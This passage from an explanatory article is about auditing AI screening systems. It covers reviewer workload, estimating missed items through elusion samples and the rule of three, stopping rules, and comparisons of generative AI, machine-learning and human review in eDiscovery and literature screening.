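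A second model is still useful for choosing what people should read first, because when it disagrees with the first model, at least one of them is wrong. Even when the models agree, a person has to check the statement before it can become a finding.

### What 182 hours of checking can guarantee

Checking all 1,089 flags at ten minutes each would take one person about 182 hours, or four and a half weeks of full-time work. The ten minutes include five to read the item and five to record a judgement and compare the summary with the source. Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes of research. At that pace and price, checking the flags would take 363 hours and cost about $19,000.

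The table compares four plans, assuming that 109 summaries contain an error and that each reviewer catches 80% of the errors in the summaries they check. For the third plan, it also assumes that the team spends a minute on each summary, chooses 200 items to forward and checks only those.

| Plan | Hours | Faulty summaries that remain |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer checks every flag | 182 | 22 |
| Two blinded reviewers check every flag | 363, plus a third reader for disagreements | 4 if their errors are independent, about 10 at a correlation of 0.3 |
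| Check only before forwarding | 51 | 4 among the forwarded items, 89 among those not forwarded |
| Check a random sample of 100 | 17 | 101 |

Full checking guarantees that a person looks at every flag, but not that the person judges each one correctly. The estimate of 22 remaining errors depends on reviewers working carefully for all 182 hours, and they may become less attentive over that time.

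Checking before forwarding ensures that a person compares every statement with its source before it leaves the team. This protects people like Daly with less than a third of the work of a full check. However, the team decides what to forward by reading summaries, so a misleading summary can still make it dismiss a true lead. If that happened to 10% of the 90 relevant items, the team would miss nine. Reading 100 of the 889 dismissed flags would find one of the nine on average, with about a one-in-three chance of finding none.

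A random sample estimates how often the summaries are wrong. If 10 of the 100 contain an error, the rate for all the flags is probably between 6% and 17%, or somewhat higher if reviewers miss some errors. A manager can use that estimate to decide whether the model is good enough to keep using, but it doesn't justify forwarding any of the other 989 summaries unchecked, because the sample doesn't guarantee that any particular one is correct.

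With about 76 hours of work, a team could check everything it forwards, read 100 dismissed flags and review 50 planted errors. This takes less than half the time of a full check and also lets the team estimate how many errors its reviewers miss. The team would still miss most of the true leads hidden by misleading summaries, and none of the four plans covers the 98,911 items that the model never flagged.

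## Estimating what the machine missed

By checking all 1,089 flags, the team can measure the system's precision but not its recall, because the 98,911 unflagged items, which nobody has opened, may include relevant ones. Suppose reviewers confirm 90 flags. If the unflagged items include 10 relevant ones, recall is 90%. If they include 810, recall is 10%, but the reviewers' results would be the same.

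Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no method can reliably limit how much the machine might have missed by reading only flagged items. Two collections could have identical flagged items, while every unflagged item is irrelevant in one and relevant in the other. A procedure that reads only flagged items must give the same answer for both. To be right about the second collection, that answer must allow for the possibility that the machine missed everything it didn't flag. Using more reviewers or more careful ones won't help unless they read some unflagged items.

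### The elusion sample

Lawyers deal with the same problem in technology-assisted review, in which software picks out the documents in a lawsuit that people should read. Their usual check is an elusion sample, a random sample of the documents that the software set aside. People read the sample, and the share of relevant documents in it, multiplied by the number set aside, gives an estimate of how many the software missed. Then:

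estimated recall = confirmed items / (confirmed items + estimated number missed)

Suppose the team reads a random 3,000 of the 98,911 unflagged items, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. The unflagged items really include 10 relevant ones, though the team doesn't know that. These are the likeliest results:

| Relevant items in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated recall | Missed items, 95% upper bound | Recall is at least |
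|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 100% | 97 | 48% |
| 1 | 23% | 73% | 154 | 37% |
| 2 | 3% | 58% | 205 | 31% |

None of the estimates is close to the true 90%, because each relevant item in the sample represents 33 in the unflagged pile. The upper bound is more useful. It is the largest number of missed items that would still give at least a 5% chance of finding so few in the sample. When the sample contains no relevant items, their true share is probably below 3 divided by the sample size, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Here that is 0.1%, or 99 items, close to the exact figure of 97. So after reading for 250 hours and finding no relevant items, the team can say only that recall is above about 48%.

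### Why rare items are hard to certify

To show that recall is at least 80%, the team has to rule out more than 22 missed items. By the rule of three, they would have to read about 13,200 unflagged items and find none relevant. The exact calculation gives about 12,100 items, or roughly 1,010 hours of reading.

Even then, the system would probably fail the test. If 10 of the unflagged items are relevant, a sample of 12,100 has only a 27% chance of containing none of them. Finding just one would lower the guaranteed recall to 71%, so the team would fail to show 80% recall for a system whose true recall is 90%. To have a 95% chance of passing, the team would need to read about half of the unflagged items.

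The sample size depends mostly on how many relevant items there are. This table gives the sample needed to show 80% recall for the same system at different base rates, if the sample contains no relevant items:

| Relevant items in 100,000 | Confirmed by reviewers | Unflagged items to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 120 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,290 | 108 |
| 100 | 90 | 12,100 | 1,010 |
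| 10 | 9 | 62,500 | 5,210 |

In the first row, the system could miss 2,250 items and still have 80% recall, and a small sample is enough to rule out more misses than that. In the last row, it could miss only two.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example also has 100,000 items, but relevant ones are common in it. A filter flags 30,000 sentences. A sample of 300 from the other 70,000 contains no relevant sentences, so the filter missed at most 853. A sample of 500 flagged sentences contains 100 relevant ones, so at least 4,983 of the 30,000 are relevant. Together, these limits mean that recall is at least 85%. In the imagined collection, a limit of 853 missed items would show only that recall is above 9%.

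Choosing items more cleverly can't avoid most of this reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum amount of reading that applies even to audits that pick each item based on the previous ones. In the imagined collection, an audit must read about 3,900 unflagged items on average to limit the risk of wrongly certifying 80% recall to 5% and have a 95% chance of certifying it when the machine missed nothing. An agency looking for a handful of attackers would therefore have to read an unreasonable number of items to certify its recall by sampling. If a vendor promises 95% recall on such a task, the figure probably comes from a test set with many more relevant items.

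### Reading near the cut-off first

Stratified sampling can help if the team has some idea of where the missed items are. The team divides the unflagged items into groups, for example by score, and reads more from the groups most likely to contain relevant ones.

Suppose the team reads the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged items and finds eight of the ten relevant ones the machine missed, leaving two among the other 93,911. To show that the machine and the extra reading together reach 80% recall, the team then needs a sample of about 10,600 from the rest that contains no relevant items. The chance of getting one is 79%, compared with 27% before. The team reads 15,600 items in total instead of 12,100, but it finds eight relevant items it would otherwise have missed.

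This helps only if the missed items have fairly high scores. A tip in slang that the model couldn't process correctly could rank anywhere in the pile. The guarantee would still be valid, but the extra reading would achieve little. Dividing the sample also has a statistical drawback, because each group needs its own upper bound and its own share of the permitted error. Splitting a clean random sample into two groups this way would more than double the upper bound on missed items.

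### When to stop reading

A team that reads down a ranked list also needs a rule for when to stop. Stopping after 200 irrelevant items in a row is unreliable when relevant items are rare. If 100 relevant items remained, scattered at random through the 98,911, a run of 200 items would have an 82% chance of containing none.

Statistical stopping rules use the same calculation as the elusion sample. The team stops reviewing once a random sample of the remaining items shows, at a chosen confidence level, that recall is at least the target. If the team checks the result every morning and stops on the first good day, that confidence level no longer holds, because each check is another chance to pass by luck. The rule has to account for repeated checks from the start.

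Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a related procedure for choosing a cut-off. The team lists several cut-offs in advance and sets a limit on missed items. It tests the cut-off that flags the most items first, moves to stricter ones until one fails, and keeps the last one that passed. Because a stricter cut-off can never miss fewer items, testing in this order lets the team use the full 5% error allowance for each test. To get valid figures for ten cut-offs at once, the team would have to divide the allowance among them. Each clean sample would then need 528 items instead of 299 to show that under 1% of unflagged items are relevant.

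### What the audit takes for granted

The guarantees depend on two assumptions. The first is that the team finalizes the system and the audit plan before anyone looks at the sample. If reviewers find a missed tip and the team changes the prompt to catch others like it, the team needs a fresh sample to certify the new version, which takes another 250 hours for 3,000 items. *ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for AI-assisted literature reviews, similarly requires teams to repeat their validation when the model, prompt, criteria or collection changes, and to keep a dated record. A tip line receives new items every day, so its recall figure could soon be out of date.

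The second assumption is that the people who read the sample make no mistakes. That is doubtful when someone reads 3,000 items of which, on average, 0.3 are relevant. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari correct for this by dividing the upper bound by the smallest share of relevant items that the reviewers can be relied on to recognise. If that share is 80%, the 99 possible missed items become 123, and the guaranteed recall falls from 48% to 42%. The team could measure the share by planting relevant items in the sample, provided the reviewers can't tell which items were planted.

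### A legal review that passed its own check

Reviewers can also lose relevant items that the machine found. In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. The reviewers decided whether each document was "responsive", the legal term for relevant to a request. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that one review used 24 people and 1,123 hours, while the other took 18 hours of one lawyer's time. The first used Relativity Assisted Learning (RAL), an older machine-learning tool that learns from reviewers' decisions. The second used aiR, a generative AI tool from the same company.

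The human team's elusion check put its recall at 100%. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the full collection and found 73 responsive ones, of which the team had caught 64%. Figures in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) explain the gap. RAL had put forward 71 of the 73 for review, but the reviewers rejected 24 of those. The elusion check sampled only the documents that RAL had set aside, so it could not include any of the 24. Cameron adds that the tool also learned from the reviewers' mistakes.

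The table for the imagined collection also assumes that reviewers confirmed every relevant flag, but they may have wrongly dismissed some. A full estimate of recall needs a second sample, drawn from the 999 flags they rejected.

### Generative AI against older methods

Redgrave's headline result was that aiR found 88% of the responsive documents and the human review 64%. Cormack and Grossman argue that the two figures measure different tasks. A document counted for RAL only if a human reviewer had also accepted it, while aiR's choices counted without any human check. They recalculated recall with the same rule for both tools:

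| Who has the final say | aiR | RAL |
|---|---|---|
| As Redgrave reported it | 87.7% (tool) | 64.4% (reviewers) |
| Human reviewers | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The tool | 87.7% | 97.2% |

The last row makes RAL look better than it was, because RAL put forward 34,409 documents, about three-quarters of the collection, and only about 9% of them would have been responsive. In Redgrave's original comparison, precision was 29% for aiR and 39% for the human review.

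Cormack and Grossman also tested S-CAL, a machine-learning method they published in 2016. It learned from 2,000 of the reviewers' decisions and did about as well as aiR. Training and running it took eight seconds once the documents were in numerical form. Unlike aiR, which offered only two usable cut-offs, S-CAL estimates its own recall and precision at every cut-off, so a team can see where further reading stops being worthwhile. They conclude that aiR is comparable to RAL but not superior, and that S-CAL and a related method of theirs are at least as effective and more efficient. They have an interest in that result, but Redgrave has made the data available for others to check.

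The margins of error are wide because the sample contains only 73 responsive documents. The 95% interval for recall runs from 78% to 94% for aiR and from 52% to 75% for the human review. In the imagined collection, a random sample would need about 73,000 items to include 73 relevant ones. The comparison also covers only one lawsuit, and Redgrave has kept its prompts secret.

Recall in this comparison means agreement with one expert. The reviewers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of those that the reviewers accepted. After seeing aiR's reasons for disagreeing with some of his "not responsive" verdicts, the expert changed ten of those verdicts. If he was right, he had originally found only 73 of at least 83 responsive documents in the sample. But he may have been persuaded by a fluent argument, and no second expert checked.

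### Relevant items that every method misses

Running several methods on the same collection and comparing what they find might take less work than checking a large random sample. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) reports such a comparison for a review of research on the social meaning of gaze. In March 2026, the lead researcher, a team of four students and seven runs of language models each screened 1,131 titles and abstracts. The lead researcher then read the full text of the records that passed and found 316 eligible.

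| Screening | Records kept, of 1,131 | Eligible records kept, of 316 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher | 477 | 262 | 83% |
| Four students | 509 | 260 | 82% |
| GPT-5.4, about 100 records at a time | 493 | 261 | 83% |
| The same, repeated the next day | 509 | 262 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4, ten at a time | 503 | 252 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4, all at once | 391 | 211 | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1, about 100 at a time | 641 | 265 | 84% |
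| Gemini 3, about 100 at a time | 714 | 244 | 77% |
| Gemini 3, all at once | 667 | 209 | 66% |

None of the nine models found every eligible record. GPT-5.4 found 50 fewer when it received all the records in one file, so recall depends on the set-up as well as the model. Newer models have since been released, but they would need the same kind of test.

The two matching GPT-5.4 runs have similar results in the table, but they disagreed on 94 records. Of these, 29 were eligible, so whether they went forward depended on which run was used. Keeping every record that either run kept would have recovered 276 of the 316 eligible records.

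Both runs also missed the same 40 eligible records, when independent errors would have produced about nine shared misses. A popular shortcut estimates the total number of eligible records from the overlap between two searches, and shared misses like these make the estimate too low. The second run found 247 of the first run's 261 eligible records, or 95%. If that were its true recall, its 262 finds would imply a total of about 277. The two runs together would then seem to have found almost everything, when they had missed at least 40 records.

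People complemented each other better. Together, the lead researcher and the students kept 310 of the 316 eligible records. The lead researcher alone kept six that the other eight screenings missed, and the students alone kept one. However, the lead researcher also judged the full texts alone, and people may tend to agree with their own earlier choices.

The design also limited which eligible records could count. The researchers read a full text only if at least one of four screenings had kept the record: the two human ones, the first GPT-5.4 run and one Gemini 3 run. An eligible record that only the other five runs had found would not have counted. Those four screenings rejected 209 records, and the researchers could not obtain the full text of another 63. Figalová and colleagues warn that recall calculated this way covers only known eligible records, and that items missed by every contributing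 method remain undetected.

A later run kept 13 of the 209 records. The researchers reread the titles and abstracts of those 13 and could not rule out two. Rereading a random sample of the 209 would have let them estimate how many in the whole group could not be ruled out.

### What a recall of 99.1% rested on

Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, did take such a sample. For a literature review on software testing, they had Claude Opus 4.8 screen 2,245 titles and abstracts in June 2026. It kept 178 and excluded 2,067. Two people then read all 178 and a random sample of 207 exclusions, without seeing the model's decisions or each other's. The model had kept 114 of the 115 records they agreed to keep, a recall of 99.1% on the records they checked.

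The people read everything that the model kept but only a tenth of what it excluded. The one missed record in the sample therefore stands for about ten among all 2,067 exclusions:

| | Relevant records the model kept | Relevant records it missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the records people checked | 114 | 1 | 99.1% |
| Estimate for the whole collection | 114 | about 10 | 92% |
| At the upper end of the 95% interval | 114 | about 51 | 69% |

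Mughal and Bilal acknowledge this. They project about nine further missed records, with a range from 0 to 50, and discuss how these could affect their conclusions. But a reader who sees only "99.1% recall" will probably assume it covers the whole collection. To judge a vendor's figure, a reader needs to know how many of the rejected items people read and whether the calculation gave those items their full weight.

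The 92% is still a good result, and it took only 207 extra readings. Relevant records made up about 5% of that collection, compared with 0.1% of the imagined one, so a much smaller sample could give a useful estimate.

### Testing with known items

When relevant items are too rare to sample, a team can test the system on items the team already knows are relevant. It could add 100 of them to the queue and count how many the system flags. If the system flagged 90, its recall for items of that kind would probably be between 83% and 94%. This takes almost no reading. *ARISMA* recommends a similar check for search terms, using studies that the search should find.

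Choosing the 100 items is the difficult part, because they must include the kinds of item that the machine misses. A test built from last year's confirmed flags, the obvious source, would leave those out, since it would contain only items that the machine can already find. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari make the same point about their own method, which requires test items drawn from all relevant ones and not only from those that the filter selected.

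The team could reword, misspell or translate known items, then count how many versions the system misses. This measures the system's fragility only for the changes that someone thought to try. Better test items would come from cases that investigators discovered some other way, such as through a witness or an arrest, and then traced back to an unflagged tip. An agency would have to search its unflagged tips after each case, and might find only a few such items a year.
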